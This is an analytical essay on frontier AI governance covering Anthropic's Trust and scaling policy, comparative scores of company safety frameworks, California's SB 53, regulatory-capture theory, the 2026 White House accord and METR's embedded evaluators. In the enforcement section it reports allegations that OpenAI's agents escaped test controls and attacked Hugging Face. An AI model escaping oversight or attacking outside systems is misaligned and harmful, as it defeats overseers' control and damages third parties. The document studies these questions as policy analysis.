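In 2026 the Trust also gained a more direct role. Anthropic's revised safety policy, which took effect in February, requires regular Risk Reports that explain why the company thinks it may proceed with its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says that the board and the Trust must both approve any report that relies partly on marginal risk, meaning how much danger Anthropic's model adds to what other companies' models already cause. This is a sensible place for a check, because a company under pressure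 will be tempted to overuse the argument that "others are doing it anyway". But the check is narrow, and the paper suggests that Anthropic could have gone further by requiring the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability.

A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has described this as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong, which is reasonable for a new kind of institution. But it also weakens the Trust, which may someday have to oppose those shareholders' interests.

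### Quiet advice, resignation and vetoes

Defenders of advisory panels can say that much good advice leaves no trace. Leaders will tell a discreet adviser about a problem they would hide from one who publishes, and they may drop a bad plan early if they can do so without embarrassment. Kolter's testimony supports this, since most of the delays he described began with a request for data rather than a formal objection. However, a company with a docile panel can make the same argument.

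It would help if a panel reported each year how many times it asked for a delay, how often the company agreed and how long the delays lasted. It could still keep the names of the models confidential. Kolter gave roughly the first of these figures in open court, with no apparent harm to OpenAI, and it is hard to see why the public had to wait for a lawsuit to learn it.

A second defence is that advisers can always resign. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people's complaints carry more weight when they are able to leave. Axon's board is a good example, since Smith paused the drones within days. But a member can resign only once, and Axon lost the people most willing to oppose its next idea. Resigning is also hardest for the advisers who know most about the models. A member of the Safety Advisory Group is an OpenAI employee and might lose a career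 and a good deal of money, while a law professor who leaves an outside board keeps her job and gains a reputation for integrity.

A veto could remedy the weakness of advisory panels, but someone would then have to hold the panels to account. Nobody elected Anthropic's trustees, and the petition against James shows how bitterly people can disagree about who is fit even to advise. A panel with a veto could block a useful medical model out of excessive caution and never meet the patients who went without it. Jasanoff's point applies too, because experts with a veto would be deciding how much risk society should accept while appearing only to assess the evidence.

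This objection is strong when the decision-maker is an elected government. It is weaker against a company, whose chief executive is also unelected and gains more from a release than a trustee does. Some arrangements also fall between a veto and advice that can simply be ignored. Accident investigators can't enforce their recommendations but do publish them, while Meta's Oversight Board can bind the company on individual posts and otherwise only advises. The rule in the Clean Air Act leaves the decision with the agency but makes it explain itself to a court, which can reject the explanation. Frontier developers have little like this. Stelling and colleagues found independent oversight largely absent from the companies' frameworks.

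A company could adopt part of the Clean Air Act's rule now by promising to publish its reasons whenever it rejects its panel's advice. This would burden a company very little if it usually follows the advice. But without a court or regulator to enforce the promise, the company would still judge whether its own reasons were good enough.

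## What published safety frameworks commit a company to

A company that wanted to promise to explain each rejection of its panel's advice would probably do so in its safety framework, and how strongly the promise bound the company would depend on the wording. A reader can ask five questions about any clause in a framework: what event triggers it, what the company must then do, who decides whether the event has happened, which words leave the company a choice, and what happens if the company breaks it.

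### Reading three clauses

Two clauses in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. In one, Anthropic promises to delay its work if it gets well ahead of its competitors. In the other, it promises an outside review of some of its Risk Reports. The shutdown clause is from xAI's 2025 framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it.

| | Anthropic: delay when ahead | Anthropic: outside review | xAI: shutdown |
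|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | A Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and the public version omits what a reader needs to judge the risk | Risks are "material and unjustifiable" |
| Duty | Delay development and deployment as needed, until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Show the report, almost uncut, to at least one outside reviewer and ask for public comments within 30 days | None |
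| Decider | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic judges the model; the chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each judge the omissions | Unclear |
| Discretion | The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic picks the reviewer, with the Trust's approval | xAI "may" shut the system down temporarily |
| Consequence of breach | No penalty | No penalty | None, since there is no duty to breach |

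xAI can't break its shutdown clause, because the clause only describes something the company may do. It tells outsiders nothing about what xAI will do when a risk turns out to be serious.

Anthropic's delay clause imposes a real duty, but only for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automated research is a plausible cause. Models can be dangerous well before they meet either condition. For those models, Anthropic commits to other measures, such as keeping protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now, but it doesn't commit to a delay.

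The clause also requires clear evidence of a lead, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is ahead of its competitors. If it is unsure, it has no duty to wait, whereas in 2025 several developers treated doubt about a model's capabilities as a reason for stronger safeguards. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. That may well be sincere, but outsiders would have no way to show that it hadn't done so.

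The review clause is easier to enforce through public embarrassment, because people would notice if a required review never appeared. Once Anthropic has called a model highly capable, the Trust alone can decide that the public version of a report leaves out too much. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, although that review may be private. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

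Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, the company must investigate, and the board gets an update every quarter. If the breach is real and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board and "may" tell the public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

### What twelve frameworks promise

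Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI did a similar but much larger analysis, scoring twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 per cent, for not mentioning the matter, to 100 per cent, and "we may consider" earned less than "we will". For example, OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it got only 10 per cent on the relevant criterion because it doesn't say what probability of such harm the company would accept.

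Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 per cent. Cohere had the lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The study scored a version of Anthropic's policy that predates its February 2026 rewrite. A company that copied the best-scoring wording on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Score with every peer's best practice |
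|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, advises and audits | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks to look for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow from banks and airlines, which have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Most AI companies haven't adopted these, or haven't written them down. In risk analysis, even the best wording in the industry scores poorly, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to do it. None of the twelve frameworks gives a number for how well a safeguard must work, such as a limit on the share of attempts to bypass it that succeed. Nine scored zero on whether they commit to looking for kinds of risk that aren't already on their list.

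All twelve also got zero for promising to let external evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression. This omission is hard to excuse, because a company needs no new science to promise that it won't edit or suppress outside reports. Without that promise, a reader can't tell whether a favourable outside report is the only one the company received. Anthropic's review clause, which is newer than the version in the study, comes close because it includes a freedom to publish, but it covers only reviewers of Risk Reports and not everyone who tests a model.

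High scores also deserve some suspicion. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 per cent, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may be better at writing frameworks, but an ambitious promise is also easier to make if a company doesn't expect to build a model that would trigger it.

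### Wording that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way, so Stelling and colleagues could compare versions. In February 2025 xAI committed itself to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately had become "we may notify".

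Google DeepMind's earlier framework set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The later version refers to "historical rates" and gives no figure. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers no longer have a named council whose decisions they can ask about.

Neither company gave a clear justification for these changes, though some may have been sensible. A factor of two may have been hard to measure, and a company can improve its practices while cutting its public description of them. xAI's timing looks worse. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the next month, had no such thresholds. This sequence doesn't prove that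 xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but it gives people reason to ask whether it did.

### Risk measured against competitors

Some frameworks judge a model's danger relative to what is already available. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Google DeepMind's later framework, unlike its earlier one, lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. The Anthropic policy in the study said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

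Every company can pass a test of added risk even when their models together greatly increase the danger. Suppose five companies each release a model that can help an attacker make a biological weapon, and an attacker needs only one of them. Together the models raise the chance of an attack in a given year from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk, because the other four would still be available, so all five pass the test.

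The companies can reasonably reply, as the industry body the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. In the example, a company that withdrew its model alone would lose customers and prevent no attacks. This is a good argument for coordination among companies, or for a law that binds them all, but it doesn't make a 3 per cent chance of an attack acceptable. Anthropic partly recognises this in its current policy, where it promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if Anthropic's own contribution is small.

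### What companies disclosed about their White House commitments

Wang and colleagues studied whether the 16 companies that signed the eight White House commitments of 2023 could show that they had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each worth one point and using the commitments' own words, and searched for what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

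The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. They averaged 17 per cent, or about eight of 48 possible points across three indicators and 16 companies. Eleven companies scored zero. Secrecy about defences may explain part of this. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the promise didn't suit them.

The White House commitments would have been hard to check even with full disclosure. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made promises about models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then available. Read literally, these promises did not cover a later model that was slightly weaker than the best of those. The White House changed the threshold for the companies that joined in September, whose promises covered any model more powerful than their own previous best.

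Stelling and colleagues score promises and Wang and colleagues score public disclosure, so neither study measures how companies behave. A company could do well in the first study with an excellent framework that its engineers ignore, and one with good security could do badly in the second because it is secretive. xAI is an example of the gap between promises and conduct. Its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

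### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a broader scope. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including safety frameworks.

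| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, got a D− or an F because they had no published framework. The index says that the existing frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold.

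The two sets of ratings mostly agree, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the index took its framework indicators and evidence from SaferAI and only the grading was separate. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader can't work out why a company got a C rather than a C+. Some indicators also measure agreement with a cause. For example, companies get credit for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, but a company could reject that statement and still run its laboratory carefully.

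The survey's one direct piece of evidence about conduct came from OpenAI, which disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company said when its outside tests took place relative to internal use. OpenAI was criticised for what it admitted, though the others may have been doing the same or worse. If raters penalise an admission more heavily than silence, companies will learn not to disclose this kind of information.

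### The case for flexible wording

Defenders of the frameworks can argue that the low scores are unsurprising. Aviation and nuclear power developed their practices over decades, often after accidents, and Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational. Companies may also do more than they disclose, partly because a detailed promise can create legal liability.

The best defence of leaving commitments open is scientific, since a fixed list can commit a company to a test that turns out to be useless. Its staff will then spend time on that test when they could be running a better one. Anthropic's earlier policies listed specific controls for future levels of capability, which the company says it found "overly rigid". It now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe and leaves open what the argument must contain.

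Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. They object to vague wording because lawmakers and the public increasingly use frameworks to hold companies to account, and vagueness makes that harder. The table of medians also shows the limits of the scientific defence. It can excuse a company for not knowing where to set a threshold, but not for refusing to say who decides or for replacing "will" with "may" without giving a reason. Older industries made these choices about authority long ago.

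### When the law enforces a company's own promises

California's SB 53 turned some of these promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer that doesn't comply with its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue for, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. This ought to make frameworks more reliable, but it also makes precise promises riskier for developers than vague ones.

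Suppose a developer plans to finish its safety tests 30 days before staff start using a model, and expects to miss that date with one model in ten. If its framework commits to the 30 days, it should expect about one violation for every ten models, and the dates would be enough to prove it. If the framework instead promises "timely testing, as appropriate", the developer can run the same tests on the same days and expect no violations. The company's lawyers will recommend the second wording even if its safety team is conscientious. The fine for a violation is small for a frontier developer, but a proven violation could also bring bad publicity and help the other side in later lawsuits.

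The law somewhat limits how vague a framework can be. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a developer faces penalties for publishing a framework that lacks the required content and for making false and misleading statements. But the more of the content a company is free to choose, the stronger its incentive to be vague. Legislators could weaken that incentive by specifying more of the content themselves, for example by requiring every framework to name the person who approves a release and the latest date for testing. Leaving out either one would then violate the law.

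Companies can also put their detailed promises in a document separate from the one the law requires. Anthropic says its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary and that it deals with SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. It published the first of these in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues chose to score the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. California may therefore be unable to enforce the policy's clauses on delay and outside review as part of Anthropic's compliance framework. Anthropic has an innocent explanation for the separation, that the law defines catastrophic risk differently. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) gives the statutory threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage above $1 billion, from certain causes. Anthropic's policy addresses dangers on the scale of threats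 to human existence. This difference may not be the only reason for the separate documents, but either way, the law doesn't necessarily bind Anthropic to its fullest account of what it intends to do.

There is little evidence yet that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened theirs before the governor signed the law at the end of September 2025, though they may have expected it.

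### Enforcement so far

California appears to have announced no fines under SB 53 by mid-November 2026. The most important case so far relies on older and broader law. In September the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and subpoenaed OpenAI. He sued on 16 November, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state says that OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight during its tests, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

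California's lawsuit against OpenAI is close to a legal charge of safety-washing. The state calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports, including an independent one, and strengthened its safeguards.

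If the state wins on the ground that OpenAI misled the public, vague wording will protect companies less than it does under SB 53. A court would consider the overall impression the company's statements gave, and a phrase like "strict controls" can mislead people even without a date or a number. Companies might respond by making more accurate claims or fewer claims.

The case could also produce evidence about conduct, which the ratings lack, but the two sides already disagree about how much OpenAI has handed over. In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, a spokesperson said the company looked forward to giving the attorney general information about the incident. The complaint says OpenAI has since supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

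## Voluntary pledges, delayed regulation and the advantage of incumbents

California is suing OpenAI under general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, and Congress still hasn't passed a law written for frontier developers. Some critics think the companies' talk of safety helps explain the lack of such a law, because legislators see less need to act when an industry appears to be restraining itself. Others say the companies warn of danger because they want strict regulation, which they can afford to comply with and smaller competitors can't.

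People often treat the two accusations as one and call it regulatory capture, which means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. But they have different premises, and evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

| Step | Safety talk keeps regulation away | Safety talk brings regulation that protects large firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Without it, voters and legislators would press for binding rules | Companies' warnings make voters and legislators want binding rules |
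| 2 | Voluntary measures persuade them to press less hard | The rules cost a small firm more, relative to its size, than a large one |
| 3 | Laws come later or demand less | Small firms and newcomers have to follow the rules |
| 4 | The voluntary measures restrict companies less than the law would have | Large firms gain more from weaker competition than they spend on complying |

The charge that companies use safety talk to delay regulation and the charge that they use it to shut out rivals rest on opposite assumptions about how such talk affects the demand for law. If a company's warnings frighten legislators into passing a licensing act, the company has failed to keep regulation away, but if its pledges reassure them, there is no act to shut out its rivals.

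Both charges can be partly true, because companies differ and the same company may want different rules in different places. OpenAI supported licensing in the United States in 2023, but Billy Perrigo reported in Time that June that it had also lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category. A company could also combine the two strategies by supporting a mild national law that overrides stricter state laws. This would spare it the stricter rules while hurting any rival too small to afford compliance with even the mild ones.

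### How a promise can keep a law away

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled how companies can pre-empt a law by regulating themselves. Citizens who want the law have to organise, inform themselves and lobby, which takes time and money. Companies can do just enough voluntarily that a campaign is no longer worth the effort.

In a simplified version, let *L* be what the law would be worth to the public, *S* what the companies' voluntary measures are worth, and *K* the cost of campaigning. Citizens campaign only if

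*L* − *S* > *K*

If the law is worth 10 to campaigners and a campaign costs 3, the companies can prevent the campaign by offering measures worth 7. If a campaign costs only 1, they have to offer 9. If it costs more than 10, nobody will campaign, and the companies don't need to offer anything. Companies should therefore restrain themselves most when the threat of a law is most serious. Maxwell and his co-authors found evidence of this in American data on toxic chemicals, where companies cut their releases more in states with more members of conservation groups.

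The public doesn't necessarily lose. In the example, citizens end up with 7 whether they accept the voluntary measures or pay 3 to win a law worth 10, and the companies avoid some expense. Maxwell and his co-authors set out conditions under which such a bargain leaves everyone better off. But the bargain depends on citizens knowing what *S* is and on companies not reducing it after the campaign ends. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep it, but an AI company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, and outsiders have trouble measuring what the framework achieves. Safety-washing could therefore delay a law that the public would have wanted, by making measures worth 2 look as if they are worth 7.

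*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, tested whether voluntary measures reduce demand for regulation, using experiments with three groups that push for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. In each group, people who learned that firms had joined a modest voluntary programme became less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

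Even activists and officials, who might be expected to notice how modest a programme was, responded this way. But the experiments measured what people said they wanted done about pollution soon after they had read about a programme. A real campaign lasts for months, which gives opponents time to point out how little a pledge contains.

### How a law can keep rivals out

In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle, who worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained why some regulations have such odd supporters. Laws against Sunday alcohol sales pleased Baptists, who objected to drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and had no legal competition that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for these laws. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI, casting people who sincerely fear the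 technology as the Baptists and chief executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers.

Another article from 1983, *Raising Rivals' Costs* by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a company can gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in staff, audits and paperwork. That is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, 1 per cent for one that earns $500 million, and 10 per cent for one that earns $50 million. The largest company might gladly pay if the law led the smallest to give up or sell itself.

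Something like this happened with privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology firms that websites use for purposes such as advertising, before and after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. Websites cut their use of these firms by about 15 per cent, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the change had faded by the end of that year, though it lasted in advertising. Neither company had campaigned for the regulation, so a large firm can benefit from a rule it didn't ask for. We therefore can't infer why Anthropic or OpenAI supports an AI law just from the fact that it would favour them.

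### What experts feared in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favor some goals too heavily over others. Most of these outcomes fit the charge of delaying regulation better than the charge of protecting incumbents.

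When asked how companies influence policy, 15 of the 17 interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, which means shaping the questions that policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over the information officials receive. The interviews show which methods worried informed people, but not how often those methods worked or whether they weakened any particular law.

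Companies have since spent much more on politics, and on opposing sides. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent over $24 million in 2024. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that prefers one national policy to separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By 2026 it was no longer safe to assume, as Wei and colleagues still could, that "industry" influence mostly pushed in one direction.

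### What the companies asked for in September 2026

Anthropic had backed bills in California, New York and Illinois that mainly required transparency, but by mid-2026 Amodei thought this was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as very slow to act. The Decoder reported that he wanted qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model. He compared this to the inspections aircraft must pass before they fly.

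In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices and can report incidents.
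2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, though he expected research to continue and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

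In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that passing laws takes time, so companies should set standards together "in parallel with the regulatory route". This is sensible if both do proceed in parallel. But in the experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, voluntary action weakened support for legislation even though nobody had presented it as a substitute.

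The second charge came mostly from officials and competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law so rival companies could discuss safety. A few days later, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when companies request regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He accused them of seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", though he named no company and said this was his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, also objected to letting a few companies write the rules under such a waiver. The Indian Express reported both reactions in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

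These critics have their own interests. Ferguson serves a president who opposes strict regulation, and Cohere competes with Anthropic and came last in Stelling and colleagues' ratings. But the waiver fits the second charge better than any other part of Amodei's plan. If the leading companies could agree to advance more slowly, each would save money it now spends on keeping up with the others, and their ranking might not change, much as in an ordinary cartel. A company outside the agreement could use the time to catch up, though, so the leaders would benefit for long only if the law also slowed everyone else.

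OpenAI didn't think an antitrust waiver was necessary. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Some antitrust experts agreed that existing law lets rivals cooperate to prevent catastrophes. They may be right about sharing information on security flaws. A joint limit on the pace of progress would carry much more legal risk, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating a slowdown.

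Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that a race driven by commercial incentives was dangerous but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a response to the earlier essay, had already answered part of this criticism. Amodei had made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead and his own company had no lead to protect, which makes simple opportunism less likely. Strict rules could still have favoured Anthropic, because even when it trailed OpenAI it was one of the few companies that could have afforded to follow them.

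### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories accepted four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking into systems;
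- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and problems get fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet and set common standards. The accord says that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so it was at least not presented as a permanent replacement for law.

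The accord's omissions matter more. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it doesn't name a common auditor or a method of testing. It also creates no legal duty. Under the four layers, auditors report to the company's board, and none of the layers requires the company to publish the auditors' findings or to stop anything in the meantime. Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would profit from stricter standards, but anyone can check her reading against the accord's text.

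In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), written for the Brookings Institution, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler objected that the accord lets the companies decide how much oversight they will have. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should make people more confident. Amodei also welcomed it but warned that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

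Zuckerberg's remark largely fits the first charge. He wanted the signing itself to reassure the public, before an auditor had examined anything. In the experiments, voluntary programmes had the greatest effect when every company in the industry had joined. The accord came close to meeting that condition, since most of the leading American developers signed it.

There is little sign so far that the pledge calmed anyone. A day later came news that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over possible harms to consumers (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). According to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026), the inquiry came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies hadn't previously disclosed. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and their leaders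 have called for a bill on AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the view that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI". People vote for many reasons, but a pledge meant to take AI regulation off the political agenda would have failed.

The FTC inquiry concerns what AI companies may have done to consumers, while Ferguson's suspicion about antitrust exemptions concerned what they may do to competitors. In August he had described competition between model developers as "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). These remarks are consistent with what he said in September, because a new law can close a market that is open today. But the cheaper it becomes to enter the market,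 the more a law would have to cost newcomers before it protected incumbents. Ferguson also said in August that his agency concentrates on companies that promise more in their marketing than their products deliver. A false claim about safety would fit that description.

### What existed by December

The embedded evaluators are the most concrete result so far. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication but can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without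 revealing the information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic seems to have granted some of this under pressure. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and disclose any limits on access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Although the promise was unenforceable, it had given METR something to bargain with, much as Christensen and his co-authors expect aspirational talk to do.

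The result still falls short of what an employee can see, because it excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and details of the models' architecture. Withholding customer data is easy to justify, but a model's design can be relevant to its risks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi called the original commitment excellent but thought that companies weren't delivering all it had promised, because protecting intellectual property made full access expensive and awkward.

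Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while six researchers would spend most of their time reading what the company produces. He suggested judging Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable. If every developer had to do that, the cost would grow with the size of the company, and the rule would favor large firms less than charging every developer the same fee.

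METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers, and in the lowest an evaluator needs the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. So when a company says it "works with independent evaluators", those evaluators may or may not need its permission to publish.

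The accord has produced less. In December its signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, but a company can hire an auditor without letting it find problems. The timing fits the model of Maxwell and his co-authors, because the companies set a date after an election had made a federal law more likely. It also fits a simpler explanation, that six large companies needed a couple of months to coordinate.

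### Where the companies stood on actual bills

Positions on particular bills are better evidence than essays, because a bill has definite terms and might pass. Anthropic and OpenAI have often taken different sides.

| Measure | Main scope | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Models costing over $100 million to train | Objected at first, then thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it and preferred federal rules |
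| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with other schemes |
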